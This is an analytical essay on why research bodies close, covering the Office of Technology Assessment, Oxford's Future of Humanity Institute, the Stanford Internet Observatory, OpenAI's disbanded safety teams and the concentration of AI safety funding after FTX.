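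In 1995 Reid compared the office's 50 major reports a year with the Congressional Research Service's 11,000. On those figures each of the office's reports cost about $440,000. But much of the research service's work was answering members' requests for information, so the two counts are not directly comparable. Staff qualifications were a better measure of whether the auditors could take over the office's work. Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican on the office's board, said that only 4 per cent of the auditors' staff had doctorates, few of them in science or engineering, compared with 58 per cent of the office's staff. He added that the auditors themselves relied on the office for technical help.

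Mack pointed out that the office had never studied the superconducting super collider, a particle accelerator, although it had been one of the largest scientific issues before Congress. Hollings replied that no committee had asked for a study, because the chairs already supported the collider and did not want one. If that is right, the office's reliance on committee requests kept it out of an important debate, and its opponents then used that absence as evidence that Congress did not need the office.

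Congress's own decisions make it unlikely that avoiding duplication was the main motive. The Senate Appropriations Committee voted to close the office, but warned in its report that merging it into the Congressional Research Service would "substantially harm" the service. The same bill cut the General Accounting Office's budget by 15 per cent, as the first step towards a 25 per cent cut over two years. Legislators who expected its auditors to take over a lot of technical work would probably not have cut its budget at the same time. Some members may have thought that most of the work was not worth continuing.

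### A cut for show

Packard called the spending bill important "in a symbolic sense" when presenting it to the House, according to the Congressional Record (1995). The bill covered 0.12 per cent of the federal budget, so it could do little about the deficit. Republicans wanted to show voters that Congress would cut its own spending before cutting everyone else's. Closing the office would save about a tenth of the $200 million they wanted to cut.

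The House could afford to keep the office. Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, pointed out that the House bill was about $26 million below its spending limit, which was more than the office's entire budget. Houghton and Hollings both offered to cut the office by about a third, and Hollings paid for the remainder with small cuts elsewhere. The Republican leaders still insisted on closure. If they had mostly wanted to save money or improve the office, one of these offers should have tempted some of them. Hollings told the Senate that members wanted "a Brownie point" for their political résumés.

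Bimber (1998), in *The Death of an Agency*, reaches much the same conclusion. Congress wanted to look financially responsible, but powerful interests kept it from making serious changes to the bureaucracy, so it chose an agency with a tiny budget, little visibility and no constituency. Blair (2013), in *Closing OTA*, describes the office as a convenient symbol, because Congress could claim to have closed a whole agency while cutting less than 1 per cent of its own budget. Both authors think the office's weak position helped make it the target.

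### Respect without defenders

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, Bimber links experts' behaviour to the structure of the institution they serve. Power in Congress is divided among many committees and two parties, so an adviser who pleases one chair by taking sides may anger several others. Neutrality is therefore a sensible strategy. Gibbons, who had followed it for 14 years, told Leary, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Neutrality won the office respect from both parties but gave neither a special reason to save it.

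The rules for requesting studies made the problem worse. Most members had never dealt with the office directly. Its supporters said that many of the members and committee chairs who were new after the 1994 election barely knew what it did. The House did not formally appoint its half of the board in 1995. Many of those who fought for the office had helped to run it. Houghton, Grassley and Senator Claiborne Pell had served on its board, and Kennedy and Senator Ted Stevens had chaired it.

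The benefits of the office's work were also spread thinly among taxpayers, who do not organise to protect an office they have never heard of. Grassley, for example, credited it with saving $368 million on a plan to buy computers for the Social Security Administration, though such estimates are generous because Congress might have found the problem anyway.

The Library of Congress had much stronger defenders. When the House voted to save the office by taking $16.5 million from the Library, the Librarian objected forcefully and senators supported the Library. Hollings then rewrote the Senate plan to leave the Library alone. Even the Library's small American Folklife Center, with about twelve staff, had a useful supporter. John Spratt, a South Carolina Democrat, told the House that he had once voted against the centre and then returned to a phone call from a constituent who chaired its board.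 Spratt spoke in its favour in 1995, according to the Congressional Record, and the centre stayed open after the office closed.

The Office of Technology Assessment did have defenders. A majority of the House voted for it, as did 45 senators. The presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and its sister bodies warned against closing it, and so did an engineers' institute that represented more than 240,000 people. If five senators had changed sides, the Senate would not have rejected the Hollings plan. The office had enough supporters to make the votes close, but its opponents ran the two subcommittees that wrote the bill, and they dominated the final negotiations.

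The Office of Technology Assessment's neutrality only partly explains its closure. The Congressional Budget Office was supposed to be neutral too, yet the Senate version of the bill gave it $2.6 million more. A new law let members object to bills that would impose large costs on state and local governments, but they needed the budget office's estimates to do it. No comparable procedure required a technology assessment. Cato Unbound quotes Bimber as saying that the technology office's role was less "formalized or institutionalized" than those of its sister agencies, and this seems a better explanation than neutrality. Peterson's experience in the late 1970s also suggests that a more outspoken office might have closed sooner.

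### Four agencies that Congress tried to abolish

Political scientists use the term policy network for the outside groups, officials and legislators who use an institution's work and will defend it. Shockley (2012), in *Policy Networks and the U.S. Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four Federal Agencies*, used the idea to compare four bodies that Congress tried to abolish in the 1980s and 1990s:

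| Body | Main work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Aeronautics Board | Regulating airlines | Closed |
| Interstate Commerce Commission | Regulating railways and road haulage | Closed |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Advising Congress | Closed |
| National Endowment for the Arts | Making grants to the arts | Survived |

Shockley argues that an active network protects an institution by connecting its supporters before a crisis and producing political support during one. Comparing the Office of Technology Assessment with the arts endowment suggests that having supporters matters more than avoiding opponents. Conservatives had campaigned against the endowment for years over work they considered obscene, while few people felt strongly about the Office. But the endowment funded arts projects across the country, so its grant recipients had an obvious reason to call their representatives.

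Only one of the four agencies survived, so it is hard to separate the effect of its network from the endowment's other differences. The endowment handed out money, while the two regulators had less work left to justify them because Congress had already deregulated much of what they oversaw. The regulators also dealt with large, well-organised industries, which shows that important clients are not enough if they will not fight for the agency. The reasoning could also be circular, because a researcher who already knows that an agency survived may find it easy to describe its network as lively. A convincing test would cover many more agencies and measure their networks before Congress voted.

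Shockley lists other bodies that closed under the 104th Congress, including the Administrative Conference of the United States and the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations. Shockley calls that Congress's cuts to federal agencies and programmes the largest that did not immediately follow a war. Both bodies were small and mainly gave advice, so the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment was not an isolated case.

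### Why it happened in 1995

Most of the complaints were too old to explain the timing of the closure. Members had raised duplication and cost before the office opened, and both came up again in 1979. Lambro accused the office of bias in 1980, and the missile defence dispute peaked in 1984. The office had also long been slow and lacked a strong constituency, although the arrival of so many members and chairs unfamiliar with the office probably weakened its support further.

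Control of Congress had changed, and the new leaders wanted to make cuts in Congress itself first. When the office was in trouble in the late 1970s, it got a new director and another chance, but in 1995 the leaders turned down a cheaper version of it. Congress's original reason for creating the office should have counted in its favour, because the Republican majority now faced a Democratic president with an executive branch full of experts.

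The office would probably have survived 1995 without the election. It might well have closed even if nobody had accused it of bias, since the leaders needed a visible sacrifice and had other arguments ready. With a stronger position in Congress, it would probably have shrunk but stayed open, as the General Accounting Office did. The election and the savings target therefore best explain the timing, and the lack of powerful defenders best explains why the leaders chose this office. The importance of the lack of defenders is less certain, because the votes were close and a few different people on the negotiating committee could have changed the result.

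## Conflict with a host as the cause

Congress had to vote several times to close the Office of Technology Assessment, and the office's opponents had to argue for closure in public. A university can close a research centre much more easily by no longer signing employment contracts, accepting grants or renting offices for it, because the centre usually cannot do these things itself.

### How a host exerts control

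The host decides which qualifications count, sets the pay scale and puts its own people on appointment panels. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Sandberg, one of its longest-serving researchers, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that the institute could hardly ever appoint senior people from other disciplines, although its purpose was to bring disciplines together.

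Staff contracts matter even more. Sandberg writes that dismissing anyone at Oxford was "basically impossible", so the institute offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30 per cent of them. Short contracts let Bostrom take chances on unusual people, but they also meant the faculty could later empty the institute without dismissing anyone.

Donors pay the host, whose administrators must accept the money and open an account before anyone can spend it. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, an administrator at the institute counted 308 emails to get the money into its account. During the first wave of COVID-19, Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the institute, led a forecasting project and wanted to extend it to the whole world, but the expansion never happened. According to Ough, a philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university's procedures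 made the grant too hard to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

The host also controls the building, the computers and the website. The institute lost the ability to update its own site in 2022. In March 2024 Lewis Hammond, one of its AI researchers, learned that the institute was closing when a university IT worker asked for his computer back.

Staff also valued their association with the Oxford name and were reluctant to give it up even when relations with the university were bad, which must have weakened their position in any negotiation.

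Outside money gives a centre little protection against any of this, and it can make the centre a heavier burden on its host. Each new researcher it pays for means more work for the host's administrators, and the centre needs the host's permission to hire more administrators, even when it has the money to pay them.

### Growth and closure at Oxford

Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 with enough money for three years. The money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million that year, then the largest gift in the university's history. Only a small part went to the institute, which had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom for its first few years. They worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, and sometimes took on less relevant research to bring in money and fit in with the academics around them.

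The institute turned towards AI after 2010, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, and much larger grants followed. Up to 2016, most of the institute's money had come from the Oxford Martin School, which Martin had endowed to support research across disciplines. The insurer Amlin and private donors had each given about a fifth. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was roughly three times what the school, Amlin and the private donors had given combined, and the donation behind it was the largest in the faculty's history.

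Just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff. Ough's chapter *The Misfit Prodigy*, in a 2025 book on people who work on catastrophic risks, describes the institute as having far more non-philosophers than philosophers and being larger than the faculty that housed it.

Much of the £13.3 million stayed unspent. Sandberg says this was because the faculty had few administrators to handle hiring and, from 2020, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Ough dates the freeze to late 2020 and attributes it to the university. Negotiation sometimes eased the freeze briefly, but the institute could not replace most of the people who left. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, moved out of Oxford in 2021. By June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. Tanya Singh, a senior operations manager who had sometimes worked 22-hour days, left that month, and the faculty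 lent the institute a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

To end the conflict, senior staff discussed handing management to a chief executive while Bostrom kept charge of the research. They also considered moving the institute to one of Oxford's colleges, to the Faculty of Physics, or out of the university. None of these plans worked. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the university closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

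In 2019 the staff drew up a shared list of things that might force the institute to close. Many staff members suggested trouble with administrators, including a hiring freeze.

### What each side says

Sandberg describes the last years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Bostrom told Ough that the faculty was used to replacing one teacher of ancient philosophy with another every forty years, but the institute needed to change its research quickly. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and other new restrictions were meant to stifle their work. Several said that relations worsened when a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to comment.

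Oxford has said very little about why it closed the institute. It told Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided on the closure after doing so. *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, says a spokesperson called the decision "difficult" and thanked the researchers. Bostrom says the university privately gave a more specific reason, which was that it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage the institute. Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted this.

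The two sides disagree less than they appear to, since Sandberg also thinks the faculty had too few administrators for an institute of that size. An overwhelmed faculty might well have frozen hiring and fundraising, especially with a large grant still unspent, but so might a hostile one. Lack of capacity explains the freeze better than the closure, because by late 2023 the institute was much smaller and should have been easier to manage. Within four months of closing it, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with new staff and a promise of "big-picture thinking". A new lab may need little administration at first, but the announcement suggests that the faculty was willing to make room for AI research in a form it liked.

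Much of the criticism of the institute comes from people who worked there. Sandberg admits that "we did not invest enough in university politics" and that the institute made several serious mistakes in its messages to other parts of Oxford. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Some of the offences were tiny, such as using Gmail instead of Outlook or travelling without risk assessments. The institute once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill.

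The more serious complaint concerned Bostrom's management. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought it well meant but told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year". Carla Cremer, another former researcher, called Bostrom's leadership autocratic and thought much of the institute's research was poor.

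The institute seems to have made the conflict worse by trying to bypass the faculty. It asked Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, and staff told Ough that the university took this badly. A big donor's support can backfire in such a dispute because the request may look like an attempt to buy an exemption from the rules.

The faculty and the institute also disagreed about what good work looked like. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued much-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". One commenter in *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, sympathised with Oxford, arguing that the institute had blurred research with activism and citing a paper that proposed a national institute for biological security. Another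 commenter reasonably answered that social scientists publish policy proposals all the time.

| Point | Who reports it | Oxford's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford closed the institute in April 2024 | Both sides | Confirms it |
| A freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020 | The institute, its former staff and Ough | Its statements do not mention the freeze |
| The freeze was meant to throttle the institute | Former staff | Did not answer Ough's detailed questions |
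| The Faculty of Philosophy sabotaged the move to physics | Former staff, as a suspicion | None |
| Oxford lacked the capacity to manage the institute | Bostrom, reporting what the university said | Has not contradicted it |
| The institute neglected its relations with the faculty | Sandberg, Cotton-Barratt and Ó hÉigeartaigh | None |

The last point is better supported than the claims about the faculty's motives, because Sandberg did not blame Oxford alone even though he had reason to. The claims of sabotage and deliberate throttling are inferences by people who had lost their jobs or their institute. They may be right, but nobody has published a faculty document that would settle the question.

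### The email and effective altruism

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic, Émile Torres, was about to publish an email Bostrom had sent to an online discussion list in 1996. In it Bostrom, then 23, asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur when describing how others would hear the claim. Bostrom published the email first, with an apology that called it "disgusting". Some of the institute's staff disliked the apology. The university suspended Bostrom and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere.

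The email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before it came out. The commenter with the most direct knowledge in the forum thread had advised a review of the institute's place in Oxford before the scandal, and described relations even then as "highly dysfunctional". Bostrom says the university denied that the email played any part in the closure. The denial is weak evidence by itself, because Oxford had cleared the email's author and would have found it awkward to admit closing the institute over it.

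But the suspension probably did harm. For about seven months Bostrom could not contact colleagues or do any work for the institute. The university refused to discuss the institute's future with staff because only the director could deal with the matter. The faculty announced its decision on the contracts a few months after Bostrom's return. The scandal may have ended the institute's last chance to negotiate, though by then the institute had already lost most of what it needed to survive.

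The institute's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time, are harder to assess. Institute researcher Toby Ord helped found the movement, and in 2021 the institute moved into a building shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In the summer of 2022, institute staff were among those who travelled to the Bahamas to discuss plans by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's richest donors, for giving money away. His cryptocurrency business collapsed late that year, and his fraud embarrassed those associated with him.

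This too came after the freeze. Oxford also had another institute with equally close links to the movement, and it did not close that one in 2024.

### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute worked in the same building and dealt with the same faculty. It employed William MacAskill, who had founded effective altruism with Ord. EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* dates its start to January 2018, with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and another £2 million promised by two private donors. If Oxford had wanted to get rid of effective altruism, this institute would have been a more obvious target.

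The Global Priorities Institute was also much more like an ordinary academic department. It lists papers in leading journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, twenty academic workshops, and a training programme whose economists went on to universities including Stanford and MIT. Ough called it "less zany" and more academically legible than its neighbour. If Bowerman is right about what the faculty valued, the institute was producing it.

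The Global Priorities Institute closed in July 2025, after less than eight years, without giving a reason. Its academic style may have spared it the quarrels that wore down the Future of Humanity Institute, but did not keep it open. It may have run short of money or been unable to find a long-term director. Eva Vivalt succeeded the founding director, Hilary Greaves, while on leave from a post in Canada, according to *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. The faculty may also have stopped wanting the institute, though no public evidence favours that explanation over the other two.

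### The Stanford Internet Observatory

A host can also stop supporting a centre it approves of if outsiders make the centre expensive to keep. The Stanford Internet Observatory studied online abuse, including child sexual abuse material and false rumours about elections and COVID-19. *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) quotes a Washington Post report that the observatory had lost most of its staff by June 2024. Two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries were under way at the time.

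The inquiry that drew most attention came from a House subcommittee led by Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican. According to Michigan Public (2024), the subcommittee alleged that government agencies, technology companies and academics had colluded to suppress conservative speech, which the accused denied. Conservative groups made similar charges in court, suing the Observatory and its researchers three times, according to an article quoted in AoIR's *Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*, a post on a mailing list for internet researchers.

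Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* broke the news and concluded that Stanford seemed to have decided that the lab was "more trouble than it is worth". Stanford strongly disputed this. In a statement on its website, the Stanford Internet Observatory denied that the university had dismantled it because of outside pressure. It said that its founding grants would soon run out and that it was looking for new money under new leadership. It also condemned lawsuits and congressional investigations that "chill freedom of inquiry".

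Both explanations could be true. Founding grants do run out, and five years is a normal age for that to happen. But a donor might hesitate to support a group that Congress was investigating, and a university as rich as Stanford could probably have paid a small team while it looked for money. Stanford's plans are a further clue, because it promised to continue work on child safety, a journal, a conference and a teaching group, but did not mention the election research that had provoked the lawsuits. The journal also had a separate grant. Tech Policy Press' *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research* records that Jordan publicly took credit for the news on 14 June, but politicians often take credit for things they did not cause.

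One of the lawsuits shows how little an opponent needs to win. America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Donald Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, brought it in 2023 for two activists. One of them, Jill Hines, claimed that a research partnership involving Stanford had helped the government get Facebook to suppress her posts against COVID-19 restrictions. The partnership had sometimes recommended that platforms act on particular posts, so the complaint concerned a real practice. But a plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which includes showing that the injury can be traced to the defendant.

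Hines could not show that the partnership had caused Facebook to act against her page. Her argument rested on timing. In September 2020 the Democratic National Committee sent the partnership more than 200 web pages, including one of her posts, and Facebook acted against her page a day later. The plaintiffs got access to the defendants' records but found no message to Facebook about Hines. Facebook had taken no action on the post the committee sent, and the records included a note that her posts on COVID-19 were outside the project's scope.

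A judge who had earlier ruled for Hines in a related case dismissed the suit in July 2026, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal on 24 November. Most of the staff had left more than two years before the appeals ruling. In *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026), DiResta, a former Observatory researcher and one of the defendants, puts the legal fees at millions of dollars and argues that the purpose was "to bleed us". She is hardly neutral about the plaintiffs' motives, but the fees did not depend on them. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026), which is just as hostile to the plaintiffs, says the Observatory had "effectively shut down" because it had become such a target.

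The Observatory therefore probably belongs under loss of function, although Stanford describes it differently. The cause was different from Oxford's. Nobody has suggested that Stanford's administrators found the researchers uncooperative, and more cooperation would not have stopped the subpoenas. A promise from Stanford to pay for legal defence and keep staff on during a case might have helped more.

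### Companies as hosts

Companies have even more control over their safety teams than universities have over their centres. A company can move a team's members to other projects in an afternoon, and it owns the computers they run their experiments on.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Less than a year later, in May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work among other groups. Leike, who had earlier worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, said publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. When Miles Brundage left in October 2024, OpenAI also disbanded the AGI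 Readiness team he led, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI.

Neither case proves that OpenAI wanted less safety research, since former members could continue their work elsewhere in the company. But a promise of computing power gave the Superalignment team no more security than £13.3 million gave Bostrom's institute. Each host still decided how much of the money or computing power its researchers could use.

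### University centres that stayed open

Oxford kept hosting research on AI risk after it closed Bostrom's institute. The Oxford Martin School, which had supplied much of the institute's early money, has its own AI Governance Initiative. In 2025 the initiative organised a workshop that drew 80 submissions at a major machine-learning conference, and took part in meetings in Geneva and Shanghai, according to its *AIGI Autumn Newsletter*.

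The initiative and the closed institute were both part of Oxford, so the university's general rules cannot by themselves explain why one closed. The part of the university each belonged to may matter more. Sandberg describes the Martin School as working across faculties, and writes that it expected its researchers to show how their work could change the world. The Faculty of Philosophy had no particular reason to want to employ engineers or advise ministers. Bostrom's institute received money from the school, but the faculty administered it, and the attempt to move to physics suggests that the institute's staff came to see this arrangement as a mistake.

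The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which opened at Cambridge in 2012, has also outlived the Oxford institute. The two had such similar interests that Sandberg calls them siblings. Ó hÉigeartaigh was the institute's administrator before becoming the centre's founding executive director, so he had seen the consequences of being uncooperative. That experience may have helped the centre survive, but so may Cambridge's different rules and the fact that the centre never had to handle a £13.3 million grant through a philosophy faculty.

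A centre's size relative to its host seems to deserve at least as much attention as good relations between them. For its first decade the Future of Humanity Institute was small, often short of money and no more conventional than it was later, and Oxford tolerated it. The serious trouble began after the institute had outgrown the faculty. The Martin School's initiative is younger than the institute was when the freeze began, and has not yet faced the same test.

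## Concentrated funding as the cause

An independent AI risk group has no host to obstruct it, but a donor can end it by declining to renew a grant without explanation, or by going bankrupt. Few of these groups have an endowment, tuition fees or many paying customers, so their funders may well be a bigger threat than elections or hosts.

### Who pays for the field

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest published by an online grant platform, estimates what the main funders give to AI safety:

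| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Smaller funders | 7 | 78 |
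| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied 72 per cent of the money in 2025. Its expected share for 2026 is 54 per cent, or 62 per cent without the OpenAI Foundation, which has not published a list of its AI safety grants. The estimates are rough and count some money twice, because one funder passes it to another. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a narrower 2025 total of $351 million, which covers technical safety research, security and building up the field. Using that figure makes its share 69 per cent.

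Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2026 Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million in the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which until then had relied on another technology investor, Jaan Tallinn. The fund uses its own panel of evaluators, so a group that Coefficient Giving turns down can still get a second opinion there, but nearly half of the money in that round came from the same fortune.

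An individual group can depend on one funder even more than the field does. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists the larger gifts it has received in *Funders*. The gifts with stated amounts total about $50 million, and 96 per cent of that came from Coefficient Giving.

### The FTX Future Fund

In 2022 the field briefly had a second very large funder. The FTX Future Fund opened that February, mainly with Sam Bankman-Fried's money, and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By September it had awarded $160 million (Kahn, 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*). That is nearly as much as Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety in all of 2024, though the Future Fund also funded other work, such as vaccine research.

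On 11 November 2022 FTX filed for bankruptcy. The fund's staff resigned the same day and warned grantees that it would probably not honour its commitments. The collapse was close to a natural experiment because it had nothing to do with how good the grantees were. If losing a big funder makes groups close, the fund's grantees should have closed more often than similar groups without its money.

Nobody seems to have traced what happened to all the hundreds of grantees, so the test has no clear result. The known cases suggest that people with little other income fared worst. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, describes a Cambridge doctoral student, Korbinian Kettnaker, who had won $158,000 but had received none of it when FTX failed. Kettnaker's college set a deadline of 31 January to find other money, and Kettnaker left the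 next day. The news organisation ProPublica had received only the first instalment of $5 million from a related Bankman-Fried foundation, but told staff it would continue the work with other resources. Our World in Data, a research website, lost nothing because its trustees had looked into the fund and refused its offer of $7.5 million.

Some grantees found a new funder in Open Philanthropy, which invited applications from people who had lost funding in the collapse. Its grants included $350,000 over three years for research at the University of Maryland on how neural networks generalise. It gave another $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers, which supported them financially but not necessarily their projects.

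Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it, because a bankrupt company's managers can try to recover recent payments for its creditors. FTX's managers recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to *FTX examiner report*. BERI, a nonprofit that supports university researchers, returned everything it had received. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, had spent nearly all of its roughly $4 million before the collapse, and FTX rejected its offer of a partial settlement. FTX's deadline for new claims did not pass until November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, so for two years a careful grantee had to treat part of its reserves as money it might owe.

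The collapse of FTX also hurt groups that had never taken Bankman-Fried's money. Open Philanthropy had no investments in FTX, but it paused most new grants for AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism while it worked out what to do. It expected many more applicants and said it would have to fund a smaller share of them. A fall in Meta's share price had already reduced its capital. Groups without FTX money are therefore a poor comparison for measuring how much losing that money hurt the others. Having two large funders also protected the field less than their number would suggest.

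### Closures while the money grew

Open Philanthropy more than doubled its spending on AI safety between 2024 and 2025. Several groups still ran out of money, or nearly did.

The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for strict safety laws. In May 2025 its director, Green-Lowe, wrote that it was spending $133,000 a month and had about $150,000 left. A year earlier, donors had written six-figure cheques after half-hour video calls. Green-Lowe estimated that at that time he needed about 80 hours to find a new employee but only one hour to raise that person's salary for the year. In 2025 the Center's funding fell by more than half. Eight funders turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund. None offered a specific criticism, but some had heard from third parties that the Center was not worth funding. It closed soon afterwards (Kraus, *AI Policy Weekly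 #77*).

Arkose introduced experienced machine-learning researchers to AI safety through one-to-one calls, and held 311 between December 2023 and June 2025. It applied to all the major funders in its area and then closed. In an earlier appeal, Arkose said several funders had described it as close to meeting their standard.

Apart Research, which runs short research competitions, asked the public for $954,800 to keep eight staff for a year. In the discussion *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, the group said that its core funding came mostly from Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund's reviewer had ranked Apart's application second among those under review, but the fund was too short of money to support it. The fund had itself relied on Open Philanthropy, which may partly explain the shortage. EA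 Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, had reported an unexpectedly large shortfall and said that Open Philanthropy no longer guaranteed it any money.

Lightcone Infrastructure ran into the same trouble more gradually. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records a two-year award of $2.96 million, of which $370,000 was an "exit grant" for part of its work. By late 2024 the group needed $3 million from the public, and in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* it blamed "a shifting funding landscape". A year later it appealed again, expecting to close if it raised less than $1.4 million. The group's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) shows it raised about $1.46 million on one donation site alone.

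Even the well-known Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2025) raised just over $1.8 million of the $6 million it sought from the public in its first fundraiser in six years. Its six years without a fundraiser suggest that it had savings the younger groups lacked.

Dependence on a single funder does not explain these cases very well. The Center for AI Policy had several donors, and Epoch AI, which relies far more heavily on one, is roughly tripling its capacity. The groups that closed had thin reserves, and their funders all turned them down at about the same time. The explanation fails altogether for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, because it had millions of pounds it could not spend and its host had barred it from raising more.

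### How long reserves last

Suppose that a group spends $3 million a year, or $250,000 a month, and has nine months of spending in reserve, which is $2.25 million. Its income covers its costs until a funder leaves. It then makes no cuts and finds no new money. If the reserve covers *R* months of spending and the group has lost a share *s* of its income, it lasts *R*/*s* months:

| What the group loses | Monthly shortfall | Time until the money runs out |
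|---|---|---|
| One funder that gave 80 per cent | $200,000 | 11.25 months |
| One of four funders that each gave 25 per cent | $62,500 | 36 months |
| All four of those funders | $250,000 | 9 months |

The group with four funders has three years to replace the one that left. It could also cut its spending by a quarter and carry on indefinitely, whereas the group with one dominant funder would have to cut four-fifths. In practice both have less time, because a responsible board keeps some money back for severance pay and leases. If it keeps two months of spending, the group that lost 80 per cent of its income has 8.75 months. Grants also take months to arrive. In May 2025 Green-Lowe expected any money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to arrive in September or October.

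The most dangerous case is in the last row of the table, where four funders follow the same adviser. They may all leave together, and the group would then run out of money sooner than if it had lost a single funder who supplied 80 per cent of its funding, because it would not have the other 20 per cent.

The chance that a group loses all its funders at once depends on why they leave. Suppose a group has four funders, and each has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent, so the group will lose a funder more often than a group with only one. But the chance of losing all four in the same year is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If all four follow the recommendation of the same adviser, that chance is 1 in 10.

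Even a little shared advice can undo the benefit of having several funders. Suppose the adviser turns against the group in only 1 year in 100, and the rest of each funder's 10 per cent annual risk of leaving is independent of the others. The chance of losing all four in a year is then about 1 per cent, a hundred times higher than if the risks were fully independent.

Real funders are only partly independent of one another. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, so several of its clients may be acting on one opinion. Moskovitz's money reaches groups through more than one fund. The Center for AI Policy also found that funders talk to one another. A commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal suggested that press coverage had affected several funders at once by making it riskier for prominent donors to support lobbying in Washington. A group should probably count as independent only the funders who would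 still give if the others' main adviser objected.

FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, has diversified its funding more than most. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters. But one of them is Coefficient Giving, another now shares a donor with Coefficient Giving, and a third, the AI Safety Fund, appears to be winding down.

### What protection costs

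An endowment gives the most complete protection, but it is very expensive. If investments return 4 per cent a year after inflation, a group needs $75 million to spend $3 million a year for ever. A fund meant to run out after ten years would need only about $25 million, and seems a better fit for a centre that wants to last a decade. The donor also gives up any say over the money. Donors who expect very powerful AI within a few years may see little point in an endowment. Coefficient Giving argues that money a group receives now is worth more than money that arrives in two years, since organisations need time to hire and plan. A university that owned a centre's endowment would still control the spending.

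Longer grants are cheaper, and Coefficient Giving has begun to make some large ones. It is giving Epoch AI $68 million over three years and Redwood Research, a technical safety group, more than $70 million over two. Such grants protect a group if its funder changes its mind. When Open Philanthropy paused new commitments in November 2022, it kept its existing ones, so groups partway through a long grant were safe. Long grants offer much less protection if the donor goes bankrupt, as ProPublica discovered. They can also increase the dependence they are meant to reduce, because a group that has doubled its staff on one grant has twice as many salaries to pay when the grant ends. Several overlapping grants with different end dates would be safer than a single large grant.

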